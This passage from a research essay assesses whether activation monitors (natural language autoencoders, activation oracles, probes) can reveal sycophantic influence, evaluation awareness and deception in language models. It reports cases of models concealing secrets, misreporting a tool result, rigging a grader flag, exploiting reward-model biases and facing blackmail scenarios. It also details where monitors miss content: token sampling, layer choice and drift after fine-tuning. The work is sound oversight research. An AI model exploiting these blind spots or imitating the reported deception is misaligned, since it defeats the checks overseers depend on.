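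In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested whether the texts distinguish these cases. The small 2026 study covers two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Sood asked the model each question twice, once plainly and once with some pressure towards one option. The pressure was a persona with a stated preference, a claim that most people chose that option, or several example questions whose answers were all the same letter. Sood counted the model as swayed if its answer moved to the favoured option.

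The NLA then described the activation at the end of the pressured prompt, before the model had answered. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words in these texts and tested it on questions it had not seen. The scores are AUROC values, so 0.5 is guessing:

- For which answer the model gave, the classifier scored at least 0.98.
- For the direction of the pressure, it scored 0.814 and 0.922 in the cases where Sood could measure it.
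- For whether the pressure had changed the answer, it scored between 0.577 and 0.601.

Even the last of these may depend little on how the texts describe the influence. The answer alone partly predicts whether a model was swayed, because a model counts as swayed only if it chose the favoured option. A classifier given only the answer scored 0.616 for the persona and 0.579 for the claim about other people, compared with 0.601 and 0.577 for one that used the NLA texts.

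Linear probes on the same activations scored 0.683 and 0.859. So the activations contained some information about swaying that the texts did not convey, and a lot of it for the claim about other people. But this doesn't show that the model represented the thought "I changed my answer because of the survey". The probe might instead have detected that the model had no firm view on the question, which would make the model easier to sway. An NLA could describe that activation accurately without mentioning a change that had not yet happened.

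The texts predicted swaying much better, with scores of 0.829 to 0.920, on a separate set of questions in which users stated an opinion. That set has only 32 distinct claims, and pressure changed the answer in 47% of trials, compared with 6% to 23% in the other tests. Sood thinks the repeated wording made the task easier for the classifier. That is plausible, but the size of the gap still varies between question sets.

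The results also depend on what reads the texts. Sood first used a language model to judge the NLA texts, and tested it by planting a unique word in every text from a swayed trial. Noticing that word would have been enough for a perfect score, but the judge chose correctly in only 43.0% of pairs for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. Sood therefore relied on the word classifier, although it can miss a statement that the verbaliser phrases differently each time.

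To find out why the texts might omit the link, Sood added a sentence to 200 texts for each NLA stating, truly or falsely, that the user's opinion had influenced the model. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, and both did worse than an unrelated sentence of similar length. This fits the view that the reward does not favour reporting such links.

Sood also claims that under this training objective, no prompt or verbaliser should be able to recover the link. The experiment can't establish this because it tested one wording on two small NLAs, and the reconstructor might respond differently to a sentence in the verbaliser's own style. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, implemented and ran the experiments, and Sood published them in a newsletter, so an independent replication would be valuable. As a next step, Sood proposes rewarding the verbaliser during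 training for stating whether an influence changed the answer.

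## Whether a description draws on the activation or only on the prompt

A description can be accurate and still tell an overseer nothing new. For example, an NLA text might report that the user prefers option C when the overseer could have read that in the prompt. A harder case is a description that goes beyond the prompt only because the describing model guessed. An activation carries a good deal of the text that produced it. Because the describing model is a capable language model, it can recover some of that text and infer how another model would probably interpret it. The resulting description would look like a report on the monitored model's processing and might often be right, but anyone could get a similar guess by giving the transcript to another model.

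One check on NLA reports of evaluation awareness doesn't rule out that they reflect only the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA texts referred to testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real traffic, and less often after rewriting made the inputs more realistic. They conclude that NLAs can identify unverbalised evaluation awareness. But a verbaliser would produce the same pattern if it recovered the gist of the prompt and judged for itself whether the prompt looked like a test.

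### Training on questions with known answers

The risk is clearest for models that answer questions about activations, because of how researchers train them. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, is a dataset for this purpose, and training on it works roughly as follows:

1. The monitored model reads a passage, such as a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), and researchers record its activations.
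2. They write a question that anyone who had seen the passage could answer.
3. The decoder, usually a copy of the monitored model, receives the activations and the question without the passage, and learns to give the answer.

If the system prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, the decoder might have to say how the model will speak in its next reply. Activation oracles belong to the same family of decoders. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the developers found that these oracles answer better if they first learn to reconstruct the surrounding text from activations.

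So both kinds of training reward a decoder for recovering text. Researchers need answers they can check, and they know what the passage contained but not how the model interpreted it. When an overseer asks an oracle about the model's intentions, the oracle has to generalise from a different kind of question.

Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tie answers more closely to the activation. Their method learns a set of concepts, represents the activation as a small number of active ones, and makes the decoder answer from those. In principle, an overseer can then see which concepts an answer depends on. But the concepts may themselves describe the prompt. If the active ones were "legal question" and "trademark", the decoder could still fill in the rest from general knowledge. Content that no concept covers would also be lost, as with an SAE.

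### How well a reader does without the activation

A simple control is to give the same questions to a model that sees only the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a benchmark that earlier papers had used to show that their methods work. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internals but not by prompting the model.

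The benchmark's questions are about facts related to something in the input, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. Li and colleagues compared three ways of answering them, using Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B as both the monitored model and the describer. The first was a decoder trained on LatentQA, which received the activations of every token at one layer. The second was Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation into an untrained copy of the model while the copy processes a question. The third gave the untrained model only the input and the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

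| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it inserted the activation at each of the model's layers in turn and a correct answer from any layer counted.

The LatentQA decoder beat the text-only model on some questions. For Llama, it named athletes' sports correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% from the text alone. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because an untrained model tends to write longer answers and can run out of tokens before stating the fact. In any case, if a describer's weights already encode that the dollar is the currency of the United States, it only has to extract which country the input mentioned. High accuracy on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a describer extracted anything more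 than that from the activation.

### Recovering the prompt

Li and colleagues then tested whether activations contain enough of the prompt for a decoder to work this way. They trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from activations. They applied these models to the benchmark, which came from a different source, and gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model that had no access to activations.

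Llama scored 0.64 on average using text reconstructed from all tokens' activations at one layer, the same as the LatentQA decoder. Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher. The best version averaged about 0.31 and scored only 0.05 on a task that asks for a star's constellation. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 when it could insert the activation at every layer, but only about 0.10 when limited to one layer.

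This doesn't prove that LatentQA decoders reconstruct the prompt internally. It shows that they could, and that the benchmark could not tell the difference.

### Facts that only one of the models knows

To test whether the describer was reading the activation or guessing from the prompt, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the monitored model on made-up biographies and interviews containing these facts. They gave the describer none of this material, so it could not have learned the facts in its own training.

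In the first version, each person's attributes matched the associations of their name, so a reader could guess them. The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only model. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, the decoder's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Although it was reading activations from a model that had learned the shuffled attributes, its answers fitted the original, stereotyped ones better. In a third version, both the names and the attributes were invented, and every method scored zero on all six questions.

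The zeros may overstate the failure, because the activations may have held little of the information at the points where the methods read them. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, while random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time.

A reversed test avoids this problem. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the decoder, then had it read activations from a model that had never seen those facts. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, whatever the activations contained. The decoder gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses from a short list of answers might account for part of this, but an overseer reading those answers would still have wrongly concluded that the monitored model knew the facts.

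Li and colleagues worked with 8-billion-parameter models and didn't test NLAs. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the monitored model, so it has the same initial knowledge. This avoids the knowledge mismatch in their experiments but makes guessing harder to detect, because a copy that recovers the prompt is well placed to guess how the original would process it.

The secret-word models give better evidence that describers can use more than the prompt, because verbalisers that had never learned the secrets still sometimes named them. Any reader might have guessed a secret word from hints in the model's reply, but in related models the word appeared in descriptions most often at the start of the assistant's turn, before the reply had given any hints. "Moon" is also in every verbaliser's vocabulary, unlike the invented attributes. A describer may be able to report a familiar concept from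 an activation but not a fact that it has no words for.

### What the original run adds

Text-only baselines test whether a reader needs activations at all. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour, or whether activations from a similar run would be enough.

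Their main task used anecdotes from people who wonder whether they have wronged someone. The user hinted at one of two answers, A or B, and the model then had to choose between them with written reasoning turned off. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers knew whether it would have, because they had run the model both with and without the hint.

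The monitor was the same model with a small set of extra weights, which became active only after the conversation had ended:

h′ = (W + m · BA) h

Here W is one of the model's own weight matrices, which stays fixed, and B and A are small trained matrices. The switch m is 0 during the conversation and 1 afterwards, so the monitor could read everything the model had computed without changing any of it. It then answered yes or no to whether the hint had made the difference. In a preliminary test, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to the model's activations or subtracted it. The monitor learned to tell which they had done, although the text contained no clue, so this design can read information that exists only in the activations.

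They trained other monitors on altered versions of each conversation: a paraphrase, the same text packed into a single message, and the same text with a system prompt that described it as a replay. All of them had to predict the result of the original run. A further baseline used only the model's confidence in its answer:

score = log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer)

If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49, the score is about −0.04. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, it is about −2.94. A score near zero means that the two probabilities were nearly equal, so the hint could easily have determined which was higher.

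| AUROC for predicting the hint's effect | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Confidence only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

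Before rounding, the original run scored between 0.004 and 0.014 higher than the best altered version. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 4 12B, and its confidence interval included zero. A second task tested whether an injected note had persuaded an agent to accept a code change, and the advantage was about 0.01 for each of the two models tested. On that task, confidence alone scored slightly higher than the original-run monitor for Gemma 4 12B, though the difference could be noise.

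The advantage was larger in the roughly 13% to 17% of sycophancy test cases where paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint made a difference. Every method did worse on these cases, with the confidence score falling by as much as 0.275, but the monitor trained on original runs did best for all four models. So the original activations seem to matter most when the model's behaviour depends on exact wording. They also helped when the monitor had to predict, from a run without any hint, whether a given hint would change the answer.

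In Oldfield and colleagues' study, the monitor received activations from the same model even in the altered runs, so the study doesn't compare activations with text alone. The original computations can also be recovered after a run. For convenience, the researchers rebuilt them by replaying the exact transcript, and the resulting monitors performed almost identically to ones trained on live runs. An overseer who has the transcript and the model's weights could do the same. The tasks were simple, with two possible answers, so the small advantage may not hold for long and complicated behaviour.

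### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues, cited by Oldfield and colleagues, made a more direct comparison with the transcript. They had Claude Opus 4.8 assess 1,294 claims about how edits to a prompt would affect Gemma-3-27B. Its AUROC was 0.814 from the transcript alone, 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with an NLA and 0.812 with an SAE. Varying how often it could use the tools, and how many tokens it could inspect, never raised the score by more than 0.004. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA.

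The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. NLA texts changed the verdict on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, and more than four-fifths of the changes were towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others, so the loss and the gain roughly cancelled out.

In one success, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. No NLA text mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't. The predictor took this omission as evidence that the reminder would not help, and it was right. It reasoned the same way about the Gilligan's Island title, where the NLA text at "Crew" didn't mention charity, but it was wrong.

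Another failure looks like guessing from general knowledge. A user asked what goals streamers on Twitch, a video platform, usually set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA texts described the model as coming up with famous streamers, which is plausible because xqc is one. This led the predictor to answer that changing the default would make no difference. With only the transcript, it had slightly favoured the right answer, that the change would matter.

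The texts contained some evidence about causes, but most of it was already in the transcript. A judge found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself draw on privileged information. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how each of the two responded to edits, using the same records for both. A model that could draw on its own internal state should predict itself better than the other model could, but neither model showed this advantage. An earlier study with the same two models did find one on a narrower task involving planted hints, so the question is still open.

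### How far the replies go

A test can't reveal an advantage of reading internals if the transcript is enough to solve it. This is a good objection to the results on the benchmark of currencies and companies. It is a weaker objection to the results on prompt edits, because the transcript-only predictor was wrong about a quarter of the time and had room to improve. It's unclear how much, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edited prompt.

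The tools do help when the relevant information is missing from the transcript. They have given auditors a clear advantage in tests on models with hidden objectives or secrets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with an NLA were better than those without at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, and could succeed without seeing its training data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that don't belong in the conversation, so an auditor can look for them. In ordinary behaviour, though, the cause is usually some feature of the prompt, and a description that mentions that feature doesn't set it apart from everything else in the prompt.

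An NLA describes one activation at a time, so it has less of the prompt to infer from than a decoder that reads them all. In the reconstruction experiment, accuracy roughly halved with a single activation, but the rough reconstructions were still enough to answer almost a third of the questions. A describer with less of the prompt can still guess, and its guesses may be worse. Overseers also usually read descriptions for many tokens, which together can contain much more of the prompt.

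A third reply is that unprompted text deserves more weight than an answer to a leading question. The oracles' answers changed with the wording of the question and included confident fabrications, which supports this. An NLA isn't asked a question, so its topic can't come from the overseer, but it can still come from the prompt, as the texts about famous streamers suggest. The NLA was also no more useful than the oracle on the prompt edits.

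An unprompted text therefore deserves more weight if a reader of the transcript would not have expected it. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four of the best-known NLA findings, including the planned rhyme and the replies in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five possible explanations. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper appeared. The explanation the NLA had pointed to was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts. The descriptions came from people who already knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An investigator would also still have to choose among the guesses. An NLA text might help with that, but the results on prompt edits give little reason to rely on it.

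In a post accompanying the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards don't compare the tools' output with what a reader could conclude from the transcript. They argue that activation tools can still provide evidence about internal states that no other method can reach, and that their own test involved simpler behaviours than those audits do. But they would treat claims about causes as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. The comparison matters for the macro flag because someone given only the script might well have guessed that `No_macro_used=True` was there to fool a grader. In that case, the NLA text corroborated a suspicion that the script could have raised.

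## Which layers and tokens the monitor reads

A verbaliser can describe only the activations it receives, and limits on compute keep their number small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs generate about 500 tokens of text per activation. A 5,000-token response from a model with 60 layers has 300,000 activations, so describing them all would take about 150 million tokens, and describing a single layer would take 2.5 million. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A monitor therefore usually reads one layer at a sample of tokens, and even accurate summaries leave out anything the model represents only at other layers or tokens.

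### Looking for suspicion at 50 tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 by sampling 50 random response tokens per transcript, skipping tool calls. A language model graded the resulting NLA texts, and one text about a test was enough to flag the whole transcript.

The grader had to distinguish texts that mention a test from texts that describe the kind of task a test contains. For questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, while a reference to the format of an Indian chemistry exam did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

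The researchers applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability benchmarks. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those 10, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. The controls were internal coding transcripts, ordinary user traffic, and traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts. The measure flagged two of the 50 coding transcripts, the only two about designing evaluations, and the researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a flag rate just above 5% does not clearly exceed the floor.

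Nobody can observe whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when the suspicion should have changed. In one check, they compared evaluations with real traffic, where the rates were low but not zero.

In another check, the researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. They added this difference to the residual stream at every layer while Opus 4.6 responded to six evaluations. This raised the measure on all six, and subtracting the difference lowered it, even on benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test. Because the evaluation prompts stayed the same, a verbaliser that only recovered the prompt and classified it would not easily produce this pattern. But because the difference was added at every layer, the check can't show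 whether the NLA would detect a suspicion that the model represents mainly at a layer the NLA doesn't read.

For the last check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. A chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just synthesised a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure was equal or lower on all eleven after the rewrite, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

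These checks support the direction of the measure but not its absolute level. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### The suspicion that the model wrote down

The blackmail evaluation was the only one of the 16 on which Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, so its transcripts provided a check on the NLA texts. The NLA measure was still lower than the count from reading the transcripts.

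The NLA texts also contained suspicion that was absent from the transcripts. According to Anthropic, when the model declined to blackmail and never mentioned a test, some of the texts still included statements like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". So on this evaluation each source had evidence the other lacked, and an overseer would have needed both.

Simple arithmetic accounts for part of the shortfall. Let p be the share of response tokens whose activations carry the content, and n the number of tokens drawn:

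P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A remark of 50 tokens, or about two sentences, makes up 1% of a 5,000-token response. Fifty draws would hit it with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. For a remark half as long, the probability falls to about 22%. For a 95% chance of hitting the 50-token remark, a monitor would need about 300 draws, or about 150,000 tokens of NLA text for one response.

This calculation assumes that tokens are drawn independently and uniformly from the response, and that the content is present at the layer the NLA reads. It also assumes that the verbaliser mentions the content whenever it receives an activation that contains it. If the verbaliser does so only half the time, the effective share is p/2, so content at 1% of tokens is as hard to find as content at 0.5% would be with a verbaliser that always mentioned it.

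Response length also affects the score. The same 50-token remark makes up 10% of a 500-token response, so 50 draws would almost certainly include part of it. Two evaluations could therefore get very different scores even if the model voiced its suspicion equally often in both. Comparisons are safer when the responses are similar in length or the content persists throughout the response.

Published rates suggest that deception may show up at only a small share of tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports tests on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest transcripts. In dishonest replies, the NLA texts indicated deception at 3.3% of tokens for Gemma-3-27B and 4.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. In honest replies, they did so at 0.4% and 0.6% of tokens. If these rates applied evenly to every reply, a monitor that drew 50 tokens per reply and flagged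 any reply with at least one such text would flag 81% of dishonest replies for Gemma and 90% for Llama. It would also flag 18% and 26% of honest replies. Drawing more tokens would catch more dishonest replies but raise more false alarms.

Sampling doesn't explain why the NLA texts for tokens right beside the written suspicion omit it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the question open. The suspicion may have been stronger at a different layer. The model may not have needed to keep it in every activation, because later tokens can retrieve information from earlier ones. The verbaliser may also have used its limited space to describe the local wording and the likely next word, which NLA texts usually cover.

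Moving the reading position by a few tokens can greatly change how often the NLA names a concept, even one it reports well. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested word analogies posed by adding and subtracting activations (in the style of "king minus man plus woman"). At the token for the last word of the analogy, a single text named the answer in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. At a later marker that opens a new turn, a single text named it in only 54% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B.

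### A signal at one token

In the rigged calculator case, which token the monitor reads could affect what an overseer concludes, as well as how likely they are to notice anything. Opus 4.6 reported its own answer, 491, instead of the tool's 492, without saying so. The system prompt included a statement that users could not see tool outputs, but also an instruction to report results accurately.

The NLA texts referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. A monitor that sampled 50 tokens from a 2,000-token response would have a 2.5% chance of including that token. If the monitor missed it, the overseer would read about arithmetic and tool use. If the monitor included it but few of the tokens nearby, the overseer would read about deception without the context that made it look less serious.

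Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ruled out a plan to deceive because the texts for the preceding tokens did not mention deception. This reading is reasonable, but it relies on those texts being complete. In the blackmail evaluation, neighbouring texts omitted a suspicion that the model had just written out, so the lack of any mention of deception at the earlier tokens is only modest evidence that no plan existed. The attribution graphs were not a test of whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

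### The same model at two depths

A monitor that reads the wrong layer can miss a concept at every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs at more than one depth in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models. An NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms about reward models and their biases, even on generic prompts. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not produce these terms, although they often mentioned individual biases. An overseer with only a later NLA might have learned that the model tends to add chocolate to recipes, but not that the model connects this habit with a known flaw in reward models.

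The researchers chose the middle layer because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there but not at later layers. They looked first at the token that opens the assistant's turn because the same work had found that such features often appear there. An overseer investigating an unfamiliar problem would not have these findings to guide the choice of layer or token.

Layer depth may also explain why replacing the activation at the couplet's line break did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan, and the same replacement consistently produced the rhyme "mouse".

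The layer that works best on average can be a poor choice for detecting a particular secret. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested descriptions of Qwen3-4B's activations at six layers between 3 and 33. Middle-to-late layers had a mild but consistent advantage, and layer 27 scored best on overlap with the reference text. Bazzani and Mossing instead tested models trained to conceal one of six words, including "snow", "jump" and "flag". Their NLA was trained only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but it named some of these words more reliably when given an activation from an early layer.

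One reason may be that content from an early layer stays in the residual stream but becomes a smaller share of it as later layers add more. Later layers can also cancel that content or convert it into something closer to a prediction of the next word. Content whose share has shrunk contributes less to the reconstruction, so the verbaliser is less likely to mention it.

The NLA for Opus 4.6 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated during training also read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. If the evaluation-awareness study used the same depth, then on any of the 16 evaluations its NLA could have missed a suspicion of being tested that was represented mainly in the middle layers. Repeating the study with an NLA that reads a middle layer would test this.

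### Giving the verbaliser several layers

An overseer could train a separate NLA for each of several layers, but this would multiply the training compute and the number of texts to generate and read. Bazzani and Mossing instead trained one NLA that receives the activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, layers 8 to 35, at a single token. It produces one text per token, so the number of texts doesn't grow with the number of layers.

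This NLA was better than the single-layer version at naming the six secret words and at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on their other tests. The gain on injected concepts is unsurprising, since the new NLA could read layer 12 directly. Its improvement on the secret words is more useful evidence because nobody had placed them at a chosen layer.

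Training still rewards this NLA only for rebuilding layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing point out that the verbaliser may leave out useful information from another layer if describing it doesn't help rebuild layer 24. They tried rewarding the reconstruction of five layers, from 8 to 24, and found no clear benefit. Reading more layers also didn't improve the NLA's ability to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because the activations hold little information about this.

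### Choosing better tokens

A monitor that can read only a few texts can do better than choosing them at random. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that earlier studies read only the last token before an answer, or eight evenly spaced tokens. Even spacing helps with long passages. Fifty tokens spaced evenly through a 5,000-token response are 100 tokens apart. If the starting point is random, they have a 50% chance of hitting a continuous 50-token remark, compared with 39% for tokens drawn at random, and they always hit a passage of 100 tokens or more. Even spacing has no such advantage when the content is scattered over single tokens.

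The study's best selector chose tokens by how far along the chat they were and whether they belonged to the system message, the user's message, the reply or the markers between them. This requires no access to the model's activations. Of the transcripts where reading every token found at least one relevant text, reading only the top 5% of tokens also found one in 99.5% for one set of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in the input) and 95.8% for models with secret words. Reading the same number of tokens chosen at random found one in 76.1% and 59.4%. For Liars' Bench, the selector's figure was only 81.3%, because the evidence was spread over the whole conversation.

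These results are promising for threats that an overseer already knows about. The selector learned from transcripts in which a judge had marked the relevant texts, and the threat appears in much the same place throughout each dataset. The transcripts were short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens. Requiring three relevant texts instead of one, so that a reader could look for repetition, lowered the 99.5% to 78.5% and the 95.8% to 56.8%.

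Sampling only from responses can also miss useful information. In the Llama models with secret words, the secret appeared in the NLA texts for 21% of tokens in the user's message, compared with 15% in the reply. The evaluation-awareness study left out both the prompt and the tool calls. In the blackmail test, however, "fake" appeared in the J-lens output while Sonnet 4.5 was still processing the prompt. An agent may also do its most harmful work in tool calls, with no written reasoning around them.

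Asking the monitored model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation covers the whole context with less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution against relying on this, because the question lets the model combine clues it may not have put together while responding, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

### Reading several activations together

A verbaliser can also receive information from many tokens at once. Bazzani and Mossing added a component that takes a weighted average of all the earlier activations in a text, with weights that depend on the current one. This made the NLA better at telling when a passage was written, which a reader would infer from clues throughout the text. It made little difference on the other tests.

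When the verbaliser received twelve consecutive activations, its longest word-for-word quotation from the passage averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Quotation alone can produce much of the reward. A reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the passage, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. The twelve-activation NLA did not score clearly worse on the auditing tests, but an overseer who can already read the transcript gains nothing from such quotations.

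To cover long transcripts cheaply, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations in a window of w tokens and generated one text for the average:

h̄(t) = (1/w) · [ĥ(t) + ĥ(t−1) + … + ĥ(t−w+1)]

Here ĥ is an activation rescaled to length 1. Averaging ĥ over a window of 64 tokens gives content present at only one token a weight of 1/64, while content present at all 64 keeps its full weight. Unrelated details from individual tokens partly cancel out.

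Widening the window of tokens hurt in one of the researchers' tests and helped in another. The NLA named secret words, which are easiest to read at a single token, less often as the window grew. In the other test, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because required information was missing, and kept the cases where it reliably invented a value without disclosing this. The NLA texts suggested fabrication more often as the window grew, until it extended beyond the invented passage. On transcripts without fabrication, about 1% of texts wrongly suggested it. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the researchers did not use this test to rank NLAs.

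Training on averaged activations, with windows of up to 256 tokens, reduced the losses from wide windows. But the best width still depends on how many tokens the content covers, which an overseer looking for an unknown problem can't tell in advance. The overseer could use several widths. For a 5,000-token response, adjacent windows of 16, 64 and 256 tokens would require 412 texts, or about 206,000 generated tokens at 500 per text. That is less than a tenth of the tokens needed to describe every token at one layer, but even the narrowest window would give a one-token signal, such as the one in the calculator case, only a sixteenth of its original weight.

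## How later training can change what a summary shows

Researchers fit a summariser, such as an SAE, a J-lens or an NLA, to the activations of one version of a model. Developers often then train the model further, for example to follow instructions better or to refuse certain requests. The model may then represent the same content differently, and the old summariser may no longer show it, even when applied to the right layer and token.

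A linear probe shows how this can happen. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the first encodes "this is a test". A probe trained to detect this learns the weights (1, 0). If further training moves that information to the second number, the probe still measures the first, which now encodes something else. The model's answers may not change, in which case nothing alerts the overseer.

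### How often an old reader fails

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens to probes. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect things like harmful prompts and personal information, then updated the models in twelve ways and left the probes unchanged. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning reduced it that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the technique, and left it below 0.70 in about one test in seven.

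Most of the content was still in the updated models. New probes that Duan trained on them regained a median of 98% of the lost performance. The losses varied by type of probe, though. Across all the updates, 57% of tests of the personal-information probes showed a large drop, compared with 8% for the probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes. An overseer who retested only one probe could easily misjudge the others.

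NLAs may cope better with small updates. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* found that when the twelve models with secret words were given identical text, the original models' verbalisers named a model's own secret at 12% to 25% of tokens and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%. So a verbaliser can report content the model learned after the verbaliser was trained. However, the fine-tuning was light, and without a comparison with retrained verbalisers, it is unclear how much the old ones missed.

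How well an old SAE fits a model after further training probably depends on the kind of training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared versions of two Qwen models and found that supervised fine-tuning introduced many features specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning mostly changed the strength of features the versions shared. An old SAE's dictionary would have no entries for the new features, so it should fit a model better after reinforcement learning, although changes in strength could still alter which labels appear in an overseer's top five.

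The effect of later training also depends on which token a probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models handle information about who wrote a text. Post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) barely affected what probes could read at the text's own tokens. At the final token, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse than before in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. In those cases, refitting the probes would not fully restore what an overseer could read at that token.

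### Drift and collapse

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, distinguishes drift, in which the content moves, from collapse, in which it disappears. For the main experiments, Dingeto trained small eight-layer models from scratch on 120,000 invented stories. Each story filled the slots of a template with details such as a name, a place and an object, so Dingeto knew exactly what an activation could contain and could check a description without relying on another model's judgment.

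The accuracy of probes fitted to one of these models fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The probes also failed completely in all six tests on a model trained from a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Models that learn the same task from the same stories can therefore need different probes.

The information had outlasted its readers. Dingeto ran the same stories through both models of a pair, collected about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted a map from the new activations h′ back to the old ones:

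h ≈ A h′ + a

Here A is a matrix and a is a constant vector. Fitting them requires running the same text through both models, but no labels. The old probe regained its original performance in all nine cases when this map was applied first. A pure rotation recovered about half of the loss, so the encoding had also stretched or skewed. Duan used a similar repair on the larger models, and it succeeded in all 111 cases that needed one. Recovering half of the loss counted as success, which is a lenient standard, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original scores.

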